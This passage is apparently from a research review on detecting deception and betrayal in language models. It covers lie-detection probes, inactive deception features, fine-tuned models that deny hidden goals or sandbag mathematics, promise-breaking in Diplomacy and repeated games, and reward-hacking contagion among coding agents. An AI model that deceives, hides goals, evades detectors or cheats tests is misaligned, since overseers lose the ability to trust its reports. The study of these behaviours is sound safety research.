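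A secret assignment can be harder to detect than this. The LessWrong post *what happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal* describes a probe on a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, for detecting agents instructed to collude with one another. The probe's AUC was 0.60 to 0.66, and only 0.55 to 0.60 on scenarios left out of its training data.

### Vague statements and false statements

A detector of false statements will miss most deception if players mainly mislead each other in other ways. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us with the open-weight model Llama 3.2 and used Gemini to classify what the players said in meetings. Of the deceptive statements, 91.2% were equivocation (vague or noncommittal language), 2.2% were falsification and 0.7% were concealment. The rest were missing or uninterpretable.

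For example, an impostor that has just killed someone in the electrical room could claim to have been in the medical bay the whole time, which is falsification, or say that it was near the storage room earlier but didn't really see what happened, which is equivocation. If the percentages are right, even a perfect detector of false statements would catch only about 1 in 45 deceptive ones.

The percentages probably overstate equivocation, though. Milkowski and Weninger sort statements from both crewmates and impostors into falsification, concealment, equivocation and unusable output, with no category for honest statements, so an honest crewmate who saw nothing could count as equivocating. Also, 98% of all statements were directives, such as suggestions to check a room next, which are rarely true or false. Milkowski and Weninger also found more equivocation in games with more ejections, which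 they attribute to social pressure, but such games usually have more meetings and therefore more talk of every kind.

The mix of deception types also depends on the task. *AgentDecept* (2026) is a benchmark of agents that use tools under pressure. It had so few real examples of concealment and equivocation that artificial ones were generated. *AgentDecept* trained separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation to avoid assuming that one direction covers all three.

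Many existing probes target something narrower than their names suggest. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight of them and points out that some "deception" probes are effectively trained to detect lies. A probe trained on dishonest instructions could still detect equivocation if it responds to an intention to mislead. That would explain why it scores higher for deception than for lying in Among Us, but the probe could also be responding to the assigned role.

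### Deception features that stay inactive

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, looked for deception features during a more clear-cut lie. They wrote a transcript of an invented game, based on the party game Secret Hitler, that stops in round six. The model is secretly the leader of the Fascist team, and the other players demand to know which team it is on. Telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once, though some had as few as two trials.

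The researchers then examined labelled features in Gemma 2 using GemmaScope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only the feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active.

Researchers turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down in Llama-3.3-70B, but the model kept lying. In a version of the game with teams of Snails and Slugs, for example, it led the Slugs but still claimed to be a Snail. The same tool did work on simpler topics, since adjusting a feature for bananas could stop the model from mentioning them.

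One explanation is that these labels describe what a text is about rather than what the model is doing. A feature for betrayal might be active on a novel about a traitor but inactive when the model conceals its own team. The feature with an AUC of 0.182 in Among Us fits this explanation. The "acts of deception" feature, with an AUC of 0.851, fits it less well, but that result comes from a different model and compares roles rather than lies.

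DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels and looked at all the features together. They gave Llama models 149 prompts that invited insider trading, and the pattern of active features separated responses that made a trade from refusals. This is weak evidence about deception, because a model can make an illegal trade without lying about it. The features that best separated the two groups had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns", so they may only show which responses contained a trade.

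### The same denial from two models

Activations may still contain information about lying even though labelled features failed to reveal it. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) looked for this information by training probes on a very large set of examples instead of searching for features by name. They trained the probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which they define as statements the model believes to be false. They deliberately exclude misleading but true statements, so the detector would miss an impostor who misleads others using only true statements.

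The training set contains 163,016 transcripts, half of which include a knowing falsehood. The researchers controlled for length and number of messages so that a probe could not use these to distinguish the two halves. Some of the transcripts are deception games played with Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's software. In many others, the user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". These transcripts cover all four combinations of honest and dishonest first and second answers, much like the table of promises and intentions in the previous section. The probes also use activations from more of the network than earlier probes did. The most flexible one, a small transformer, combines activations from six layers and many tokens.

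The most demanding test used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. One version makes up citations when it answers questions about AI safety. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each version about its own goal and about goals it did not have. The same denial could therefore be a lie from one version and true from another, and nobody could tell which from the transcript alone. The researchers removed the written reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?". They scored the activations once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", then took the difference between the two scores, which cancels out much of the influence of the topic.

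The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two trained to believe that the user is female or male, and only 0.63 for the one trained to do badly at mathematics.

Seven of these versions came from Cooney and colleagues, whose simpler probes had struggled with the same kind of denial. On their 13 fine-tuned models, a probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52 and an AUC of 0.75. The gap suggests that much of the problem was the threshold, which was set using ordinary requests. But even with a perfect threshold, this probe would have done worse than the newer ones did on most of these models.

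However, the probes were no better than the model's own answers to the follow-up question. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying a lie, without using a probe, and got a median AUC of 0.913 across the eight versions, compared with 0.908 for the probe. This can work even when the model denies having a goal, because it may still give an admission more probability than an honest model would.

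The eighth version shows that how well a detector works can depend on which character the model is playing. This version's hidden goal is to steer customers who ask about renting computer chips toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only if the prompt marks them as business customers. When the model denied this goal to a business customer, the probe's AUC was 0.997. When it gave the same denial to a customer on the free plan, the AUC fell to 0.75. At a threshold where the probe flagged 2% of honest answers, it flagged only 2% of these free-plan denials.

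Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character that serves free customers may "believe" that it has no hidden goal. Similarly, in a repeated game, if a model cooperates in early rounds and turns on its partner only when a later situation prompts it, a probe might find nothing to detect at the start.

The results of *Telling FIBS* and *The Secret Agenda* are compatible, because a detector trained on many examples can combine weak signals from several layers even if no single feature with a suitable label is active. Neither paper shows what causes a model to lie, since steering had no effect in *The Secret Agenda* and *Telling FIBS* measured only detection. The main tests in *Telling FIBS* use tasks other than social games, so its results are better evidence for a fairly general representation of falsehood than for a reliable detector of impostors.

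### Labels that assume a belief

All of these scores depend on correct labels. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that calling an output deceptive usually relies on an unchecked assumption about the model's beliefs. The paper gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned a response to the name, without aiming to mislead her.

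A further problem is that prompts can change what the model represents as true. When told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini kept to this identity under most questioning. The paper concludes that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, so its answers should not be called lies. In another scenario, Gemini played a secret agent hiding a security breach from the president. It described its own stiff posture and steady voice as if writing fiction, and it readily dropped the role when asked. This looks more like writing a character who lies than trying to deceive the reader.

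Players with deceptive roles do not lie in every statement, so a player's role is an imperfect label for lies. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, analysed 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 models, and stress that a wolf may state facts and a villager may be mistaken. The players' wording also gives cues to their roles. Five language models could tell wolves from villagers by a single statement in 60.8% to 70.2% of cases (chance is 50%), even after the researchers had excluded players with special powers. A probe trained on role labels could pick up the same cues without detecting any falsehood.

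Asking the players themselves works no better. In *WOLF* by Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), models playing Werewolf labelled each of their own statements as honest or deceptive. Werewolves called 56 of their 74 statements deceptive, but villagers, who had no reason to lie, called 107 of their 150 deceptive, apparently because they counted caution and omissions as deception. The paper's total for analysed statements is 324 in one place and 7,320 in another, so the exact rates are doubtful. Still, a probe trained on such labels would learn very little about lying. Cooney and colleagues found a related problem in Llama-3.3-70B, which falsely confessed to hidden behaviours in answer to 17.5% to 20% of questions about them.

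The main reply is to detect something easier to establish than deceptive intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues detect knowing falsehoods, and most of their training examples contradict a fact stated earlier in the same transcript. This works well for games, because an impostor whose prompt records that it was in the electrical room contradicts that prompt when it claims to have been elsewhere. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* considers this approach promising but notes that it still requires knowing what the model believes, since a model can repeat a falsehood it learned in training or play a character.

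Cooney and colleagues tried to verify models' beliefs directly. For example, they trained models that treat the user as female but deny knowing the user's gender. When one model translated "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form "allée", which shows that it used the information in other tasks. The researchers also kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the belief. They admit that this verification is circular, because proving that a model secretly holds a belief is already a form of lie detection. It also limits the test to lies that researchers can recognise in some way.

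The model trained to do badly at mathematics shows how hard it still is to verify that a model is lying. Cooney and colleagues reported that it reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions, which they took as good evidence that it believed it had this goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues, whose probe had an AUC of only 0.63 on the model's denials, argue that it may not hold this belief when someone simply asks about the goal. The AUC rose to 0.93 when they put an example of the behaviour in the prompt. This supports their view, but the example may also have given the model information it would not otherwise have represented. A low AUC can therefore mean either that the probe failed to detect a lie or that the model was not lying.

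A model that tells a well-verified falsehood in Among Us may still only be playing its assigned role, because the rules make lying part of the game and every player knows it. Negotiators similarly expect false claims from each other about their best price. A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with promises would be a better test in this respect, since a player can do well there without ever lying.

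## Whether models betray consistently over a whole game

To betray a partner over a long game, a player first has to earn the partner's trust. Most evidence on whether models do this comes from closed models, so it consists of moves, messages and written reasoning. Some of these models defect exactly when a partner can no longer retaliate, but it is harder to tell whether they had planned to.

### Cooperation rates of 25 models

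In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. Ten of the games test cooperation, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three public goods games. Affonso replaced the names of the moves with randomly assigned neutral letters, so a preference for the word "cooperate" cannot explain the results. The average cooperation rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round Prisoner's Dilemmas.

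These rates are a poor way to rank the models, because the models faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other as well as fixed strategies such as tit for tat. The nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, once each per game. As a result, Opus 4.6's partner had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose overall cooperation rate was 39.8%. If Haiku's partners had cooperated as often as Opus's and Haiku had responded as it usually did, it would have cooperated in about 51% of rounds after the first instead of 37%, closing nearly half the gap to Opus. This adjustment is rough, since how often a player's partners cooperate depends partly on the player's own moves. Different opponents don't explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, because it cooperated only 2.1% of the time after its partner had cooperated.

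The table shows how often six of the models cooperated, in percent. The last two columns cover all rounds after the first.

| | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 100 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 100 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 86.9 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
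| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 62.5 | 41.1 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 62.8 | 0.4 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 89.7 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

### The last round

Every prompt stated the current round and the total number of rounds. Affonso distinguishes three responses to the approaching end. GPT-5 Nano defected from the start, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated until the last round and then defected, and Opus 4.6 mostly kept cooperating. People usually cooperate in 10 to 20% of last rounds.

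Gemini 3 Pro's drop in cooperation is the clearest sign of well-timed defection in the study. It cooperated in 33 of 61 games in round nine and in none of them in round ten. The best possible strategy against tit for tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, while constant cooperation earns 30 and constant defection 14.

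A last-round defection against a partner who is still cooperating is a betrayal in the sense used here, but the model may not have planned it. It could simply check the round number each time and choose the best move for that round. Affonso found that the Gemini 3 models' reasoning mentioned trust and reputation through round nine, then switched to terms about strategy and defection. That fits both a plan to build trust and exploit it and a model that reconsiders once the end arrives. Researchers could separate the two by revealing the length of the game only in round ten. If the early rounds looked the same as when the model knew the length from the start, it had not been cooperating to set up the final defection.

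Opus 4.6's 57% cooperation rate in round ten includes games in which the partner had already defected, and Opus rarely cooperates after that, so the figure doesn't mean that it betrayed 43% of loyal partners. Its usual habits would produce a 57% rate if about 59% of its partners had cooperated in round nine, which is plausible because retaliation builds up over a game. Its cooperation rate also barely changed between round nine (40 of 72 games) and round ten (41 of 72). Opus 4.6 probably cooperated with nearly every partner who was still cooperating, including in the last round.

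Affonso suggests that the frontier Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, since their reasoning refers to fairness and mutual benefit to the end. Alternatively, they may not apply backward induction, but defecting in the last round takes only its first step, which is noticing that nobody can punish a defection any more. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have noticed this, because its cooperation fell from 60.9% to 32.2% in the last round, while Sonnet 4.6's stayed at 58.9%. It seems unlikely that the newer model lost the ability to see that, so a change in disposition is the better explanation, though the study doesn't test it directly. Single-round games against strangers would help distinguish a general unwillingness to defect from something like loyalty to a partner, which would lead a model to defect in those games but cooperate in round ten.

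The patterns do not simply depend on which company made the model. GPT-4.1's cooperation dropped almost as sharply as Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newer Google model, also defected in the last round of every game, but it had cooperated in only 30.4% of the rounds just before, so it had less trust to exploit.

### Promises in Diplomacy

Players cannot talk in these games, but they can in the board game Diplomacy, where seven players compete to control Europe around 1900. They negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time, and nothing binds them to their promises. An army usually needs another player's support to win a contested territory, so players have to make alliances and often have chances to break them. Meta's earlier Diplomacy program, Cicero, needed special training, but researchers now also have ordinary language models play the game.

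The best-known stories come from matches the media company Every ran in June 2025. Every's *AI Diplomacy* describes OpenAI's o3 scheming and manipulating other models, while Claude often stubbornly chose peace over victory, and says the most successful models learned to lie and betray. These are impressions from watching selected games, and they don't measure how often any model broke its promises.

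In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) counted the promises that four models broke over eight games each. The models always played France, against small open-weight opponents. GPT-4o picked out France's clearest promise from each negotiation and judged whether France's next orders kept it. The average share of promises broken ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. The table shows the percentage broken for each kind of promise.

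| | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 18.9 | 10.4 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| **Qwen3** | 34.1 | 25.3 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| **Mistral-Small** | 28.7 | 23.2 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| **Kimi K2** | 49.3 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 71.8 |

Duffy and colleagues infer that the models understand strategic cost, because they break the promises that would restrict them most. Incompetence could produce much the same pattern, because keeping a promise of support takes one particular valid order, while keeping a promise of neutrality requires no action. The game rejected 6 to 14% of the models' orders in the main benchmark. With the simplest prompts, Mistral-Small told its units to stay where they were 58.9% of the time, which keeps most promises of neutrality and breaks most promises to help. The judges counted a promise as broken when a model failed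 to act on it in this way.

The first two columns are therefore better evidence of betrayal, because a player has to act to break those promises. Kimi K2 broke them nearly three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but even this difference depends on an imperfect judge. When Duffy and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times on 50 messages, with different amounts of randomness, agreement between the runs was only 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

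The method is also a poor measure of patience, because it compares each promise only with the next orders. A player who kept every promise for ten game years and then attacked an ally would look highly reliable. Duffy and colleagues credit the models with sophisticated timing, but these counts cannot support that claim.

Duffy and colleagues found that o3 had a smaller lead over Kimi K2 when players could exchange messages, which fits poorly with o3's reputation as a schemer. Its lead was 3.1 points without messages and 0.65 points with them, and the smaller lead could easily be chance. They suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory. They did not count o3's broken promises, so there are stories about its deceptions but no measure of how often it deceived.

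### Signals in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) measured the gap between words and actions on a finer scale. In its simulation, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's action, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which scored 1,000 on the study's scale. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, not their scores.

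Claude and GPT-5.2 acted as they had signalled 72 to 75% of the time, and Gemini 50%. Payne calls this deception spontaneous. The models chose when to mislead, but the set-up required a separate signal and action, which could differ, much like the planning prompts in the promise experiments.

Claude comes closest to the patient betrayer. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. Once the crisis turned nuclear, 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had signaled. Part of this contrast comes from sorting the turns by the action taken. Even a player who picked signals and actions at random would exceed its signal in most of its extreme actions, because few signals are that high. Sorting by the signal instead would show how far an opponent could trust a threat or a reassurance.

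GPT-5.2 changed the most when a game had a deadline, losing all four of its open-ended games but winning six of eight with a time limit. In one of these, it showed restraint for 18 turns. On turn 18 it signalled 350 and acted at 80. On turn 19 it signalled and chose 725, an expanded nuclear campaign, but a random accident, which the simulation occasionally adds, raised the action to 1,000, all-out war. Payne presents this as a model exploiting its reputation for not following through, but the strike it chose matched its announcement, and nothing in the account shows that the earlier restraint was preparation for it.

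Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, by turn 4 of one game. The evidence for the deadline effect also comes from few games, and the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the scenarios may have mattered as well as the time limits. Still, GPT-5.2's behaviour resembles Gemini 3 Pro's last-round defection in that a known end to the game made a restrained player much more aggressive.

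### Choosing the traitor's role

Among Us and Werewolf assign the traitor's role, so they cannot show whether a model would choose it. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) introduces a five-player game in which every player secretly chooses a role before each of three missions. Cooperators earn points by completing the mission and identifying traitors. Defectors earn a bonus for sabotage if the cooperators don't catch them. The researchers balanced the rewards so that both roles were worth considering, and presented the same game in ten scenarios, including a hospital, an insurance company and a fantasy quest.

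Across 12 models released up to 2025, the share of cooperator choices ranged from 95% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude defected mostly in two stories, cooperating 76% of the time in the fantasy quest and 74% in a story where the "cooperators" are criminals and the defector works with the police. In the other eight stories, it cooperated at least 98% of the time. When it defected, it was the most successful saboteur, so its low defection rate doesn't reflect a lack of skill.

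Other models' choices depended heavily on the story used to present the game. Gemma 3 27B always cooperated as an insurer but only 12% of the time as a police officer, though the underlying rules were the same. This difference is hard to reconcile with a stable readiness to betray.

The same model can also behave differently across games. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the fewest promises of the four models in Diplomacy, but it chose the traitor's role in LieCraft four times out of five. In Affonso's games it cooperated 28.5% of the time. Keeping a promise, accepting a treacherous role and choosing a selfish move are different decisions, and the rate of one poorly predicts the rates of the others.

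Newer models also betray when a game gives them a good reason. In *Fig*, Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026) built a system that rewrites games to encourage a chosen behaviour. To encourage betrayal, it might add a trusting partner who relies on a promise, so that the model can build credibility and break the promise late in the game. In October 2026, they reported that five models told to play to win attempted betrayal in 49.7% of episodes. The models were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8 Max Prime, Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They left out Claude because it refused to play.

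This rate measures how the models respond to temptation, not how often they betray in ordinary play. The added temptation may not have been the main cause of the betrayals. In the eight games with a matching unmodified version, attempted betrayal was 9.4 percentage points higher in the modified version, but the confidence interval, from −15.2 to 31.9, includes zero. The results combine all five models, so they do not show whether one of them accounts for most of the betrayals.

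The models attempted to sustain a false belief over several turns in 54.8% of the deception episodes, but many attempts failed before the model had fully carried them out, and others failed to achieve their purpose. Gu and colleagues conclude that models struggle to keep up a deception over many turns. This is the most direct measured evidence on consistency in late-2026 models, and it suggests that they are more willing to attempt long deceptions than able to sustain them.

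### Reasoning and free-riding

Several studies from 2025 suggested that models become more selfish when they reason before answering. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a public goods game with four players. Each player starts with some points and either keeps them or puts them into a shared pool, which the game doubles and divides equally. A player gets back only half of each point they contribute, so keeping the points leaves the player with more whatever the others do, although everyone gains if everyone contributes.

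The researchers compared models from the same families with and without reasoning, in 100 trials each. The table also includes three pairs from Affonso's study, whose figures cover ten kinds of games, most of them repeated. Each pair of figures shows the cooperation rate without reasoning, then with it.

| | One public goods decision | Affonso's cooperation games |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o and o1** | 96%, 20% | – |
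| **Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking** | 100%, 2% | – |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 99%, 93% | – |
| **DeepSeek V3 and R1** | 23%, 0% | 31.0%, 36.6% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | – | 28.5%, 26.5% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | – | 39.8%, 39.3% |

The large drops of 2025 barely appear in the newer pairs. The games differ too. DeepSeek's R1 cooperated less than V3 in the single decision but slightly more in Affonso's games. Careful reasoning about one's own payoff leads to defection in a single round, but in a repeated game it can also lead to reciprocity, because cooperating now may earn cooperation later.

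Some of the original effect may come from the kind of reasoning the researchers asked for. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o work through 15 steps, its cooperation fell from 96% to 33%. GPT-4o had written the steps itself from the original prompt, and in one five-step example, the last step was to "ensure self-interest".

The older reasoning models still cooperated little when the game was repeated. Li and Shirado also ran groups for ten rounds without telling the models how many rounds there would be. Groups of four GPT-4o copies earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 copies earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. GPT-4o then contributed less, and cooperation in groups with two of each model ended below 50%.

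Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar divide in groups of seven over 15 rounds. Players could contribute up to 20 tokens per round, and could join a group whose members paid to reward or punish each other. Models without reasoning contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, while versions of o1 and o3-mini contributed 5.4 to 12.6. However, more reasoning did not make o3-mini less cooperative. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Across the same settings, its earnings fell and punishment became more common relative to reward.

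Reasoning models can also withhold help when doing so gains them nothing. In Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, ten copies of a model each held pieces of information that the others needed. Sharing carried no penalty, and their instructions were to maximise the group's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of the best possible result, o3-mini 50% and o3 17%. All three reason before answering, so reasoning alone cannot explain the differences.

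To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. With automatic sharing, o3 reached 95% of the optimum, so it could do its own part of the work. With automatic requests, it reached only 15%, because it still had to decide whether to share. The cause is less clear for o3-mini, which fell from 50% to 17% with automatic requests. It had answered 95% of requests in the normal version, so the number of automatic messages may have caused part of the drop. Withholding help in this game is also not strictly defection, since it doesn't change the withholder's own payoff.

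### How partners change a model

Most of the models in Affonso's study cooperate less after a partner defects, which is ordinary reciprocity. Contact with a selfish or dishonest partner might also change how a model behaves more generally, which would be more worrying.

*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) tested this with yes-or-no questionnaires about character. Four open-weight models answered the questionnaires before and after playing five rounds of a three-player social dilemma that included conversation. The prompt described the measured player only as a competitive game player. In some games its two partners had the same prompt, and in others one partner was benevolent and the other had instructions to win by any means, including lying. The table shows the change in the share of answers that matched each trait, first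 with partners that had the same prompt and then with the mixed pair.

| | Agreeableness | Machiavellianism |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | −0.17, −0.32 | +0.06, +0.36 |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | −0.09, −0.15 | +0.14, +0.25 |
| **Qwen2.5 72B** | +0.04, +0.03 | −0.09, −0.08 |
| **gpt-oss-120b** | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, +0.01 |

Two of the four models thus gave markedly more antisocial answers, especially after meeting the malicious player. The game was still in the models' context when they answered, so they may have stayed in character as ruthless competitors. Repeating the original prompt during the game increased the shift, lowering Llama's agreeableness by 0.46. This fits the explanation, because that prompt includes an instruction to be competitive. Reminding the models of their kinder traits mostly prevented the drift, but the reminders came from the same collection of statements as the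 questionnaire. The study measured answers, not moves, so it does not show that the affected models would betray their next partner more often.

Evidence about actions comes from programming tasks. In Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (November 2026), agents had to write code, but one of the tests was faulty. An agent could act honestly by reporting the faulty test or submitting correct code that failed it. Agents cheated if they wrote code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade. This cheating harms whoever relies on the code rather than another player.

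Agents based on gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, so they had no example to copy. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

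Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Showing them that the graders had rejected the cheat did little to prevent cheating, so the example itself seems to have influenced them, and not just the evidence of what the graders would tolerate. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

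Cheating has also spread outside a designed experiment. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that picked up fraudulent mathematical proofs from a shared library, and tbreak reports that about 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers. Such incidents are weaker evidence that agents influence each other than an experiment that controls what each agent sees. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses another incident, in which agents shared exploits on a message board, and notes that those who found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

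## How cooperation changes from the base model through post-training

Assistants from different developers cooperate at very different rates. In the largest direct comparison of assistants with their base models so far, which covers only small open-weight models, the base models cooperated more on average. A common explanation for the differences between assistants, that training on human feedback makes models agreeable and therefore more cooperative, predicts the opposite. However, several of the base models seem to have given much the same answer regardless of the payoffs.

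### The memory curse

That comparison builds on *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which copies of seven open-weight models played four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. The prompt showed between 0 and 80 past rounds and gave the probability of another round as 99%. Many models cooperated most when they could see only a few past rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, gpt-oss-20b cooperated 92% of the time with two visible rounds and 21% of the time with 80.

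Liu and colleagues call this decline the memory curse and report it in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. Some of the 18 declines are small. Mistral-7B's cooperation in a trust game, for example, fell from 38% to 35%.

Cooperation depends on what the visible history contains as well as on its length. When the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with made-up rounds of mutual cooperation, real cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. A player who sees 80 rounds can keep reacting to an old defection long after the partner has returned to cooperating, but the defection soon drops out of view for a player who sees only two.

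Written reasoning often made the decline worse. In the game where reasoning had the largest effect on Llama-3.3-70B, the model with 80 visible rounds always cooperated when it answered directly, but only 7% of the time when it reasoned first. The researchers suspected that the models had stopped thinking about future rounds, so they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning from a public goods game. Its cooperation with 80 visible rounds rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game and from 85% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which was not in the training data. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

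### Seven model families at three stages

The results so far come from finished models. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines at which stage of training the memory curse appears. The study tested three versions of models from seven open-weight families, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds and could see either the last 2 rounds or the last 40. The prompt again gave a 99% chance of another round and asked for a short rationale before each choice.

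The seven games had 84 payoff settings. The game closest to a Prisoner's Dilemma is a three-player donation game. Each player starts the round with 2 points and can give up c points so that each of the other two gets b points. If c and b are both 0.6, everyone earns 2.6 when all donate and 2 when nobody does, but a player who keeps their points while the others donate earns 3.2.

Keeping the points always pays more in a single round. But if the other two players use grim trigger, and so never forgive a defection, a defector gains c now and loses 2b − c in every later round. With a probability β of another round, donating does at least as well when

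β(2b − c)/(1 − β) ≥ c, which simplifies to β ≥ c/2b.

This threshold ranges from 0.42 to 0.91 across the payoff settings. The stated probability was 0.99, so self-interested players could have sustained full cooperation in every setting.

The table shows the average cooperation rate with 40 visible rounds, in percent.

| | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference or reward training |
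|---|---|---|---|
| **Donation game** | 54 | 14 | 10 |
| **Public goods game** | 58 | 38 | 37 |
| **Common resource** (taking less leaves more for all) | 65 | 31 | 23 |
| **Volunteer's Dilemma** | 76 | 47 | 40 |
| **Assurance** (a project pays only if enough players join) | 87 | 76 | 78 |
| **Traveler's Dilemma** (size of claim, 0 to 100) | 40 | 67 | 62 |

Post-training increased cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma, so it did not reduce cooperation in every game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim an amount. Both receive the lower claim, and the player who made it also gets a bonus at the other's expense. High claims are good for both players, but each gains by slightly undercutting the other. Models made higher claims after post-training.

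Liu and colleagues measured the memory curse by comparing cooperation with 2 and 40 visible past rounds. They averaged results across the six games with two choices (those in the table except the Traveler's Dilemma, plus a trust game). The longer history lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in base models, 8.1 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.9 after preference or reward training. It lowered cooperation in all seven model families at both later stages, but in only two of the seven base models.

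Most of the change therefore appears with supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. But the data cover only seven model families, and the 95% interval for the extra decline after supervised fine-tuning, about 0.2 to 13.7 points, barely excludes zero. The further decline of 2.8 points after the last stage could be due to chance.

The apparent effect of preference or reward training also depends on the number of rounds, so a researcher who tested only single decisions could easily conclude that it makes models cooperative. In a single public goods decision, models with this training contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than models with only supervised fine-tuning. In repeated play with a long history, they contributed 0.8 points less often. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the difference went from +2.7 to −7.3 points, and it fell in every model family.

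### Whether the base models were playing the game

The base models may have been choosing almost at random. Their cooperation rate of 54% is close to the 50% expected from random choices in a game with two options, and their average in the donation game stayed between 53% and 54% however much a donation was worth to the others. If so, post-training taught the models to respond to incentives rather than removing a willingness to cooperate. The public goods results give this some support. As the return on each contributed point fell from 0.8 to 0.4, cooperation fell by about 3 percentage points in the base models and by 10 or 11 at the later stages.

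The results for individual families show that the average is misleading. Each cell gives the figure for the base model, then after supervised fine-tuning, then after preference or reward training. The first two columns show cooperation rates, in percent, with 40 visible rounds. The last column shows the change, in percentage points, from 2 to 40 rounds across the six games.

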